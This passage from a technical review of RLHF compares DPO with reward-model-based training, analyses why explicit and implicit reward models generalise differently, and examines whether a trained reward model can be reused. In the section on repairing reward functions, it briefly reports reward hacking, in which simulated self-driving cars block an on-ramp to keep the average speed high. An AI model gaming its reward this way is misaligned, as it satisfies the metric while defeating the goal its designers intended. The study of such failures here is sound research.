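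GPT-4o compared the results on 600 held-out posts. The online arm did clearly better, although Swamy and colleagues had tuned offline DPO until it scored well above its results in earlier papers. The gap in win rate stayed between 10 and 12 points when they varied the number of human-labelled pairs. An online round also improved a finished DPO policy more than a second pass over the original pairs did.

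To check whether the online policies had simply learned to produce text that GPT-4o prefers, Swamy and colleagues computed a score that does not involve that judge. It measures how well the policy fits the human labels, with a penalty for distance from the reference policy. Adding an online round after offline DPO improved this score too.

The online arm still differs from the offline arm in having both fresh answers and labels from a reward model. One of their follow-up experiments helps separate these differences. They built a new preference dataset from the fine-tuned model's own summaries, with GPT-4o as the labeller. Offline DPO then trained on answers from the policy's starting point, as the online arm did, and the two arms performed about equally well. Relabelling the same kind of answers with a reward model therefore did not improve the policy. But another round of training, in which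 the reward model ranked answers from the finished DPO policy, did improve it, so the reward model was useful once the policy had moved away from the answers in the labelled data.

### Explanations that did not hold up

That result is hard to square with the data processing inequality, and Swamy and colleagues went through several explanations before proposing their own.

One possible explanation is that training on fresh answers is valuable in itself, as Tang and colleagues concluded in an earlier study. Swamy and colleagues reply that, because of the inequality, those answers add no information about preferences. Given the reward model, one could in principle compute the best policy without sampling from the current one, but fresh answers might still make the computation easier. Swamy and colleagues compare this to a Sudoku, which gets easier as more squares are filled in, even if it already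 has only one solution.

To test this, they added posts from the fine-tuning data to the online round, which nearly tripled the number of fresh pairs. The win rate barely changed, so more redundant data did not help further. However, the original 93,000 posts may already have given the policy all the benefit it could get from such data.

Swamy and colleagues accept that offline DPO's failure to keep the policy close to the reference, as in the three-answer example from Xu and colleagues, contributes to the gap, but it may not fully explain it. In earlier studies, adding to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh answers did not fully close the gap. SimPO, a direct method with no reference policy, also performs well on several benchmarks. In Swamy and colleagues' own study, both arms used the same form of regularisation.

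A reward model may also help because it can learn from a wider range of data than a policy can. Swamy and colleagues grant that this is true of some problems. For example, a model can learn to recognise a successful route through a maze from examples of routes that do and do not reach the exit, but to walk the maze it needs to know the right turn at every square. For summarisation, however, the reward model still helped when all the labelled summaries came from one fine-tuned model, so the variety of the data cannot be the main reason it helps.

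The last candidate is that explicit reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. Lin and colleagues found good evidence for this. They trained both kinds of reward model from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, each on one of three datasets, and tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons on held-out pairs and in more than 90% on the other datasets, where it led by 3 points on average and by at most 7. It was also more accurate when they changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the model that wrote the answers.

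Swamy and colleagues agree with the finding but do not think it explains much, because it leaves open why two models with the same data and the same starting network should generalise differently. In their experiments the explicit model was more accurate even on held-out pairs from the original dataset, so its advantage was not limited to unfamiliar data. A model that scored a summary by summing its tokens' log-probabilities did worse, and DPO's implicit reward, which also subtracts the reference policy's log-probabilities, did worse still. The same ranking appeared in best-of-n sampling as n grew.

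### Judging as an easier task than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, an example of what computer scientists call a generation-verification gap. Neural networks, even large ones, tend to need fewer examples to learn a simple function than a complicated one. If a simple reward function accounts for people's choices, the reward model can learn it from the available pairs. The second stage then has to search only among policies that are optimal for simple reward functions, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

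The explanation suggests that a small reward model should be enough, though it doesn't require the reward model to be smaller than the policy. In their tests of best-of-n sampling, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

The hypothesis also predicts that the online advantage will disappear on tasks where judging a response is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways.

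The first experiment made the writing task easier by asking for two-word summaries. Summaries this short take little planning, so the policy to be learned is about as simple as the reward. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training pairs. With this change, adding an online round after offline DPO gained at most about one point on a test set enlarged to 6,000 posts.

They then made the judging harder by using ROUGE-L as the reward. This metric measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears, in order, in the model's summary. To judge by ROUGE-L, a model would have to know the reference summary for each post, and then it could just write that summary out. With this reward, the online round did not improve the score, but a second pass of offline DPO improved it slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

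Both results fit the hypothesis, but they do not rule out the rival explanations. A reward model that has to predict the reference summary will probably rank new answers badly, and bad rankings would not help a policy under any of the rival explanations either. Two-word summaries may also leave less room for any improvement.

The steady gap of 10 to 12 points is also hard to interpret. If the reward model's advantage is that it needs fewer labels, the gap should eventually close as labels accumulate, but it did not shrink over the range that Swamy and colleagues tried. They suggest that the dataset is far too small to identify the best policy for summarisation. That could be right, but they would give the same explanation for any dataset on which the gap persists, so their experiment could not have counted against the hypothesis.

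### Verifying without generating

An implicit reward model is also a policy, so raising its score for a correct answer makes it more likely to write that answer. But *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can learn to judge answers without learning to produce them. A need to learn both therefore can't be why it ranks answers less accurately.

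This is because the implicit reward measures the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain correct answer once in a trillion attempts. With β at 0.5, a reward of 1 means the policy makes that answer e², or about 7.4, times as probable, so it produces the answer about 7.4 times in a trillion. If the wrong answers keep roughly their old probabilities, the implicit reward ranks the correct answer above all of them, even though the policy almost never produces it.

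They confirmed this on the task of finding Hamiltonian cycles, which has a well-known generation-verification gap. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits each point exactly once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists know no fast general method for finding a valid one. Each prompt described a network of ten points, and the two answers were orderings of the points, only one of which formed a valid cycle. If a network has only one Hamiltonian cycle, 20 of the 3.6 million possible orderings describe it.

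Razin and colleagues trained implicit and explicit reward models from Pythia-1B on 1,000 examples. In picking the valid cycle on 200 new networks, the implicit model had an accuracy of 0.993 and the explicit model 0.980. When they prompted the implicit model to write a cycle for each training and test network, it produced no valid cycles.

This result is about the accuracy of reward models, while Swamy and colleagues were trying to explain the quality of policies. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the result is compatible with that explanation. A policy trained with DPO could be worse because writing good responses is hard, even if its implicit reward can judge them well. But the experiment undermines part of the evidence for the hypothesis. Swamy and colleagues took the lower held-out accuracy of implicit models as a sign that these models were learning something more complex. On Hamiltonian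 cycles, where the difference in complexity should be large, the accuracy was not lower.

### How an implicit reward model depends on particular words

Razin and colleagues propose that implicit reward models rely more on the exact tokens in an answer. They reach this conclusion by calculating how one training step on a labelled pair changes the score of some other answer, *ȳ*. To keep the calculation manageable, they assume that training changes only the last layer of the network. For an explicit model, the change is proportional to

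$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(\bar y)\;\propto\;\big\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y_w}-h_{y_l}\big\rangle$$

Here *h* is the network's vector for a prompt and answer, and the angle brackets are an inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The new answer's score rises if its vector is closer to the chosen answer's than to the rejected answer's. Language models tend to represent texts with similar meanings by similar vectors, so training on one pair can also improve the scoring of an answer that shares no words with it.

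For an implicit model the corresponding formula has a term for every pair of tokens:

$$\Delta r_{\text{implicit}}(\bar y)\;\propto\;\sum_{k,j}\rho_{k,j}(y_w)\,\big\langle h_{\bar y_{<k}},h_{y_{w,<j}}\big\rangle-\sum_{k,j}\rho_{k,j}(y_l)\,\big\langle h_{\bar y_{<k}},h_{y_{l,<j}}\big\rangle$$

Each term compares token *k* of the new answer with token *j* of a training answer, and the vectors now represent the text before each token. The weight ρ is positive if the two tokens are identical. If they are different words that would both fit in the same place, ρ is likely to be negative, so a close match in meaning moves the score in the wrong direction.

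A one-word example shows why. Suppose a policy answers a question with "yes" 40% of the time, "certainly" 30%, "no" 20% and "nope" 10%, and a training pair says that "yes" beats "no". The training step adds one unit to the policy's internal score for "yes" and subtracts one from that for "no". Because the probabilities must still add up to one, every log-probability then falls by the average change, which is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The results, for a very small unit, are:

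| Answer | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|
| yes | +0.8 |
| no | −1.2 |
| certainly | −0.2 |
| nope | −0.2 |

The reward for "certainly" has fallen by exactly as much as the reward for "nope", even though "certainly" means the same as the chosen answer, so the model has not learned which of the two is better. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, for one-token answers when only the last layer changes, an implicit model ranks pairs of unseen tokens no better than chance, however long it trains. An explicit model can rank them correctly if its representations separate them in the right direction.

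In a test of this idea on full sentences, four small language models were trained to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four fixed wordings of each. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original wordings perfectly. On new wordings, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%, which means they almost always preferred disagreement.

The choice of paraphrases may have made this result more extreme. Two of the four disagreeing sentences in training began with "My judgement", and both of the new agreeing sentences began with "My response", so a model that had learned to penalise answers beginning with "My" would get the new pairs wrong. That would still be reliance on surface cues, as Razin and colleagues claim.

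### Paraphrase, translation, maths and code

Their larger experiment used six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with three random seeds. They trained each kind of reward model on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the UltraFeedback test answers. Random guessing would score 50%.

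| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, held-out | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench maths | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
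| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, held-out | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench maths | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback, held-out | 48.7% | 47.5% |

The explicit models did better when the wording changed but the meaning didn't. They also did better on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the same cause, since new answers to similar questions differ from the training answers mostly in wording. The largest gap, 98.8% against 51.5%, appeared when models trained on one set of maths problems judged another.

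After training on chat, the implicit models did better than the explicit ones, or about as well, on maths and code. They also did better on code after training on maths. When trained on maths and tested on chat, both kinds of model scored at or below chance, so the small differences there mean little. Explicit reward models therefore don't cope better with unfamiliar data in general. The results of Lin and colleagues might suggest that they do, but those experiments tested chat, question answering and summarisation, and did not include code or mathematical reasoning.

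Razin and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations for the gap, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An explicit model usually scores only the network's representation of the finished answer, while an implicit model adds up terms from every token. The explicit model kept its lead when they let it use all the intermediate representations, and also when they dropped the reference policy from the implicit reward.

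Explicit models also left wider gaps between the scores of the two answers in a pair, averaging 1.01 standard deviations on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, compared with 0.81 for the implicit models. Members of the same team had previously proved that reinforcement learning makes slow progress when the rewards for different answers are too close together. An explicit reward model might therefore train a policy more effectively than an implicit one that ranks answers equally well.

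### What neither account explains

The results on maths and code are a problem for both explanations. If judging is easier than writing, an explicit reward model should have its greatest advantage in mathematics, where writing a correct solution is hard. But after training on chat, the explicit model's accuracy on RewardBench's maths problems was close to chance, while the implicit model's was 73.7%. Reliance on particular words would explain why an implicit model loses its usual disadvantage when the subject changes, but not why it is 22 points ahead. More surprisingly, implicit models were much less accurate on these problems after training on other maths problems (51.5%) than after training on chat. Razin and colleagues say other factors must be involved and leave them to future work.

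Two-word summaries are a problem for the token-level account in particular. Its proof concerns single-token answers, so it gives no reason to expect the explicit model's advantage to disappear when answers are very short. Yet Swamy and colleagues saw the online gain fall to about one point on two-word summaries. This isn't a contradiction, because the experiments measured different things and the two-word summaries in the test may have reused many words from training. Comparing the accuracy of the two kinds of reward model on that task would be a simple way to find out whether the explicit model keeps its advantage there, but nobody has done it.

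The studies also disagree about familiar data. Lin and colleagues found that the two kinds of model did equally well on held-out pairs, while Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points on UltraFeedback, a dataset both teams used. Dataset size may explain part of the disagreement. Razin and colleagues had only 2,000 training pairs, and they note that Shi and colleagues constructed a case in which explicit models need fewer pairs than implicit ones. But dataset size cannot explain all of it, because Swamy and colleagues found a gap with about 93,000 pairs.

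The evidence is weakest on whether a scorer that ranks answers more accurately also produces a better policy. Razin and colleagues measured only ranking accuracy, and in the experiments by Ivison and colleagues a large improvement in the reward model's benchmark score did not improve the policy. The two-round experiment by Lin and colleagues tests this most directly, since it changed the scorer and then measured the policy, but it used one model with 2 billion parameters. Repeating it with larger models, and with maths and code among the prompts, would test whether implicit scorers produce better policies in the areas where they rank answers more accurately.

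## Can a trained reward model be reused?

An old argument for learning a reward is that it transfers better than a policy. A policy specifies what to do in each situation, while a reward specifies which outcomes are good. If someone moves a wall in a maze, a robot that follows memorised turns will run into it, but a reward for reaching the exit is still correct and can be used to train a new policy. The argument comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) cites Ng and Russell (2000) for the idea that a reward describes the desired behaviour succinctly.

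The argument fails if the learned reward describes the route instead of the goal. A reward for turning left at the second junction may train a good policy in the original maze and a bad one in the altered maze. According to *oIRL* (2020), rewards inferred from demonstrations usually have this fault because they are entangled with the environment's dynamics, or how actions change the situation. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method to separate the reward from the dynamics. The resulting rewards could train policies even when the dynamics changed significantly, and did so much better than rewards from earlier methods.

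In RLHF, a developer can reuse a reward model in four ways:

- to continue optimising the same policy;
- to choose among finished answers, either for a user or for a training set;
- to train a different policy;
- to judge answers in another language or on another task.

Choosing among finished answers is the least demanding way to reuse a reward model, because the answers are already fixed. If the reward model is used to train a policy, the policy may start to produce answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

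### Rewards that could not train a second policy

Christiano and colleagues train a reward model and a policy together. The policy produces the clips that people compare, and then trains on the updated reward. Researchers usually report how well this original policy performs. McKinney and colleagues instead froze the finished reward model and used it to train a new policy from random starting weights. They simulated the comparisons from a known reward, so they could score both policies with that reward.

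McKinney and colleagues' first environment was HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that earns its reward mainly by running forwards. Every run used 2,000 comparisons of short clips. They varied only how much the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, up to a total of 8 million steps. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and then five new policies on each reward model. When the original policies trained for longer, they performed better, but the new policies performed worse.

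They suggest that the choice of clips caused this. In a run with 8 million steps, most of the clips showed good running, so the reward model had little training data on the transition from bad to good. A new policy starts out bad and needs guidance on that transition. In a run with 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range more evenly. In a small grid world, extra training of the original policy did not make the new policies noticeably worse.

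Another cause appeared in a larger grid world, where two rooms were joined by a narrow gap and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original policy spent most of its time in the inner room, so few comparisons covered the outer room. The reward network could therefore output almost anything there, and it sometimes gave an outer cell a higher reward than any inner cell. Some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with a true reward near zero.

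Averaging the rewards of five networks prevented these failures, because the averaged reward was less likely to be far too high. Every new policy then did at least as well as the original. Averaging hardly affected the original policies, so a researcher who tested only those would have missed both the problem and the improvement.

McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward works only for the original policy is a way of learning a policy, not a reward. Their environments are simple, though, and they do not claim that the same causes operate at larger scales. RLHF also starts from a fine-tuned language model that already writes reasonable answers, rather than from random weights, so a new policy may begin much closer to the answers in the labelled pairs. The HalfCheetah problem seems most likely to recur when developers repeatedly refit a reward model to the answers of an improving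 policy and discard the older comparisons.

### Repairing a reward and optimising it for longer

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports more success with retraining. Its method starts with a human-written reward function and uses preferences to learn a correction to it. In one environment, a simulated motorway, the written reward was the average speed of the traffic. The self-driving cars learned to keep the average high by blocking the on-ramp so that other vehicles couldn't join.

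Each round of the repair trains a policy on the current reward and compares that policy's behaviour with the behaviour of a reference policy supplied in advance. If the written reward ranks a pair correctly, the loss discourages any change to the scores. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the loss favours lowering the worse behaviour's score over raising the better one's.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained new policies from scratch on the repaired rewards. These policies were close to optimal in all three environments for which they report this test: the motorway, a simulation of pandemic lockdowns, and one of insulin treatment for diabetes. When they continued training beyond the number of steps used during the repair, performance held steady on the motorway and improved in the pandemic simulation, but eventually deteriorated in the diabetes simulation. They therefore recommend training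 a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair.

The written reward may explain why retraining worked better here than for McKinney and colleagues, since it gives some guidance even about behaviour that no comparison covers. In a grid world where an agent waters tomatoes, the repair method did not reach near-optimal performance when it started from a random network instead of a written reward. Learning a reward from scratch was also unreliable there. After 1,800 comparisons, one learned reward gave points for every visit to a tomato plant, because behaviour with more visits had always won the comparisons. The true reward counted only the first visit to each plant, but the policy trained on the learned reward stayed at a single plant.

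All the preferences in these experiments were simulated, and none of the policies were language models. In a language-model experiment, Swamy and colleagues fitted a reward model once to human labels and used it for an extra round of training, which improved a policy that had already trained on those labels with DPO. One extra round is much less optimisation than the diabetes policies went through.

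### Choosing answers is easier than training on the scores

Developers often use a reward model that someone else trained, and public benchmarks rank these models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a high rank predicts good results. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer and three incorrect ones, so guessing would score 25%.

Malik and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling by having one 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks, including maths, coding and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then scored the answers, and the highest-scoring answer to each question was selected. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the average quality of the answers it selected was 0.87. A benchmark is therefore a good guide to choosing a reward model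 for this task, even if the reward model was built for another policy. Filtering a training set requires similar judgements, so the result probably applies there too, but they did not test it.

Training was less predictable. The researchers used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tulu policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO, and a version that Tulu's developers had trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. The best PPO policy beat the DPO version, but most of the differences between reward models did not carry over to the policies. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies about as good as the DPO version.

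The exceptions were reward models that did not match the policy. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model started from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model, even if it ranked near the top of the benchmark. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training, so even this small difference in lineage mattered. A reward model trained on different prompts from those used in PPO also did worse, though by less. Relaxing the KL penalty did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a top-ranked reward model to their own model, instead of reusing the finished reward model.

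This advice weakens the case for reusing reward models, since a developer who follows it has to train a new one for each family of policies. But reuse does not always fail, since Lanchantin and colleagues obtained their large gains from online DPO with an off-the-shelf reward model. The PPO experiments also covered only reward models with the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) as the policy, so they provide no evidence about reward models with a different one.

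Malik and colleagues found that other benchmarks also predicted best-of-n results well and PPO results poorly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench was correlated with worse results after RLHF.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, the average squared distance of an answer's score from the policy's mean score:

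$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here *r̄* is the mean score of the answers the policy writes. Answers it hardly ever writes contribute almost nothing to the variance, so the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another.

Suppose a prompt has three answers, and A is truly better than B, which is better than C. One policy writes A and B half the time each and almost never writes C. Another writes A and C half the time each and almost never writes B. Two reward models give these scores:

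| | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance, policy writing A and B | Variance, policy writing A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate model** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| **Less accurate model** | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 of 3 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |

For the policy that writes A and B, the accurate model's mean score is 0.95, so A is only 0.05 above average. The first training step raises the policy's internal score for A in proportion to A's probability times this lead, which is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. With the less accurate model, the lead is 0.5 and the increase is proportional to 0.25, ten times as large. That model is wrong about B and C, but this does no harm at first because the policy almost never writes C. For the policy that writes A and C, training is faster with the accurate model.

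Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least of the order of the variance to the power −1/3. A variance 100 times lower, as in the example, makes this minimum about 4.6 times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow where training with a very inaccurate one is fast, and that the best reward model can depend on the starting policy. These two proofs assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every answer.

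None of this matters for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. Given answers A and B, the accurate model picks A whether A scores 0.1 or 1 higher than B. This helps explain why an accuracy benchmark predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They fitted five reward models to its judgements, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy's own answers and how many from the UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth reward model was the true reward with its scores squeezed together but their order unchanged. The table shows four of the rewards, after adjusting them all to the same scale:

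| Reward used in training | Variance for the starting policy | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted only to the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Fitted only to UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on a learned reward model even worked better than training on the true reward. This advantage faded with longer training, because with learned models the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall.

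After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated with the variance at 0.83 and with an average of variance and accuracy at 0.94, but it correlated negatively with accuracy alone. These figures come from only a handful of rewards, one of which was built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation may not hold in general.

High variance isn't enough on its own either. Razin and colleagues also used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama policies. The one with the highest variance, RM-Gemma-2B, produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise correspondingly. The best reward model differed from policy to policy.

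Some differences between scores are also undesirable. RewardBench 2 includes questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. If a reward model scores "red" far above "green", its scores for that question have high variance, but training on them would only make the policy's answers less varied.

Low reward variance could be one reason reward models from another lineage worked poorly for training the Tulu policy. In the Pythia experiment, the reward model fitted to the policy's own answers had twice the variance of the one fitted to UltraFeedback, and a borrowed reward model usually hasn't been fitted to the new policy's answers. The two studies don't establish this link, but measuring the reward variance of Malik and colleagues' 17 models for the Tulu policy would test it.

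### Another language, another task

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) studied reuse across languages in *Reuse Your Rewards*. They trained reward models on human ratings of summaries in six languages: English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. They then used each model to improve summaries in the other languages, with both best-of-n sampling and PPO. They also tested reuse on chat in English, Spanish and Russian, but only with best-of-n, because reinforcement learning did not work well on that dataset.

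The foreign reward models generally helped. In some language pairs, human judges preferred the improved policy's answers to those of the fine-tuned starting model more than 70% of the time. An alternative is to machine-translate the ratings and train a reward model in the target language. Both methods were compared with the starting model on summaries across all 30 language pairs, using a larger language model as the judge. Best-of-n with a foreign reward model won 58.8% of comparisons, and the alternative won 57.5%. The difference is small, but a single foreign reward model can also serve many languages, which avoids training one for each.

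Sometimes a reward model trained in another language even did better than one trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model learns to favour particular words in its own language, and that a policy writing in another language rarely produces those words and so can't exploit them. They have only weak evidence for this. A simple formula based on word counts accounted for 65% of the variation in reward models' scores for text in their own language and 63% for text in another, a difference of two points.

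As in the other studies, a reward model's accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness. The Vietnamese reward model predicted ratings in its own language hardly better than always guessing the more common one, yet it still improved summaries in other languages. The accuracy ranking of the source languages barely predicted which would produce the best policies. English was most often the best source, and English preference data is also the easiest to find.

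These experiments changed the language but little else. The task stayed the same, and the policy and the reward model started from the same multilingual network, so they had the matching lineage that Malik and colleagues recommend. All six languages are also fairly well represented in training data. Wu and colleagues expect worse results where the quality of an answer depends on culture.

Reusing a reward model on a different task looks harder. In the experiments by Razin, Lin and colleagues, explicit reward models trained on chat had close to chance accuracy on one set of maths problems, though not on code. As the Vietnamese example shows, a policy trained with such models could do better or worse than you would expect from their accuracy.

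### Reusing an implicit reward

Developers can also reuse a DPO-trained model as a scorer. *RewardBench* (2024) evaluates the implicit rewards of DPO models alongside explicit reward models. Developers can also use those implicit rewards to rank samples or label new training pairs.

One drawback of scoring responses with a DPO-trained policy is the extra computation. The developer has to run both the policy and the reference policy, whereas an explicit reward model can be much smaller than either. For a policy the size of InstructGPT, the two networks would have 350 billion parameters in total, about 58 times as many as OpenAI's reward model. A developer could instead use DPO to train a smaller model purely as a scorer, but the scorer would then no longer be a by-product of training the policy.

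Scoring answers by log-probability alone, without the reference policy, would halve the computation. Swamy and colleagues found such a scorer more accurate than DPO's implicit reward. However, the developer has to train the scorer that way from the start, because an ordinary DPO policy's log-probabilities also reflect how likely the model was to give an answer before preference training.

The other drawback of an implicit reward is that it scores some kinds of answers less accurately than an explicit one, especially answers in new wording. This can limit how much a policy trained on the scores improves. In the two-round experiment by Lin and colleagues, the policy improved much less when an implicit reward labelled the fresh answers than when an explicit one did.

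## What could a reward model tell us about people in principle?

Developers fit a reward model to people's choices, but its scores may not measure what those people value, even if the model is perfect and trained on unlimited labels.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if some set of scores reproduces the labellers' choice probabilities, training such a model recovers those probabilities for every pair the labellers compared. Otherwise, training finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that were compared more often. At best, then, a reward model accurately records how often people pick one answer over another.

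### Scores for different prompts are not comparable

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a medical question 3 and 2, and two poems 1 and 0. These scores don't show that people value the medical answers more, because labellers only compared medical answers with each other and poems with each other. Such comparisons fix only the differences within a prompt, so the zero level of the reward is arbitrary for each prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.

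A trained network still outputs scores for both prompts, but their relative level depends on its starting weights and how it generalises, not on anyone's judgement. *ResponseRank* (2025) extends this to whole subjects. If labellers never compare coding answers with answers on other subjects, there is no basis for comparing scores between them.

In DPO, the reference policy sets the zero level of the implicit reward. In the earlier two-answer example, the implicit rewards were 0.59 and −0.41 instead of 1 and 0 because they leave out β log *Z*. A different reference policy would shift both numbers even if the labellers' preferences stayed the same.

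The arbitrary zero level does no harm in training. Adding a constant to every answer's reward shifts every policy's average reward equally, so the best policy stays the same, and best-of-n sampling picks the same answer. The constants do matter when a researcher averages scores by topic to find out what people care about, or when a developer rejects every answer below a fixed score.

Differences in reward between answers to the same prompt are more informative, but their size is meaningful only if labellers' choices are noisy in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Under that model, labellers should choose the better answer 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and 95% of the time when it is 3. If they always chose the better answer, the fitted difference would grow without limit, however slight the advantage. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward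 Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that noisy comparisons of this kind reveal more about a reward than noiseless ones, which reveal little beyond a ranking. A ranking is not enough to train on when outcomes are uncertain, because knowing that A is better than B and B is better than C does not tell us whether B is better than an even chance of A or C.

### Rewards for single steps

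Tasks with several steps have a further ambiguity, called potential-based shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, with a potential of zero where the task ends. Then change the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* by action *a*:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this change never alters which policies are best.

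Suppose a robot in a maze gets a reward of 10 for reaching the exit and nothing before that. Now suppose the halfway point has a potential of 3, every other place has a potential of 0, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The robot now gets 3 for reaching the halfway point and 7 for going on to the exit. If it turns back, it loses the 3. Every route to the exit is still worth 10, so the best policy is the same. But someone reading the new reward would think its designer valued the halfway point for its own sake.

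Comparisons of short clips can separate the two rewards, even though comparisons of complete runs from the start cannot, because only the second reward makes a clip of the robot reaching the halfway point better than a clip of it standing still. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of clips determine the reward of every possible step if people compare clips of all lengths, including empty ones. If all the clips are equally long, adding the same bonus to every step changes no comparison. In a task that the agent can end early, such a bonus could teach it to keep going for no reason.

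For a language model, each step is a single token, but labellers usually judge whole answers, so their choices constrain only the total reward. A developer could divide that total among the tokens in many ways, and the labels would not show which words people liked. The arbitrary constant for each prompt is a case of shaping in which each prompt has its own potential.

Some ambiguities that are harmless in training matter when a developer reuses the reward in a different environment. Suppose an action leads to a win or a loss with equal probability. A reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss gives the action an average of 0.5, and so does the reverse, so demonstrations of good behaviour in this environment fit both rewards. If the action wins 90% of the time in a new environment, the first reward averages 0.9 and the second 0.1. Comparisons avoid this problem because labellers can compare a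 win with a loss directly. However, comparisons do not constrain the reward for situations that were impossible in the original environment, which a new environment may contain.

### One score for people who disagree

So far all labellers have shared one reward. Now suppose that 60% of them mildly prefer answer A, which they value 1 more than B, while 40% strongly prefer B, which they value 10 more than A. If all of them always choose their favourite, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The fitted difference is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 in favour of A. Very different populations would produce the same score:

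| Labellers | Choices for A | Fitted difference, A minus B | Average difference in value, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% prefer A by 1, 40% prefer B by 10 | 60% | 0.41 | −3.4 |
| 60% prefer A by 10, 40% prefer B by 1 | 60% | 0.41 | 5.6 |
| All prefer A by 0.41 and choose noisily | 60% | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The reward model ranks A first in every case, and its score reflects neither the split nor how strongly people feel. The last column also relies on the assumption that one person's 10 is comparable with another person's 1, which comparing answers cannot establish.

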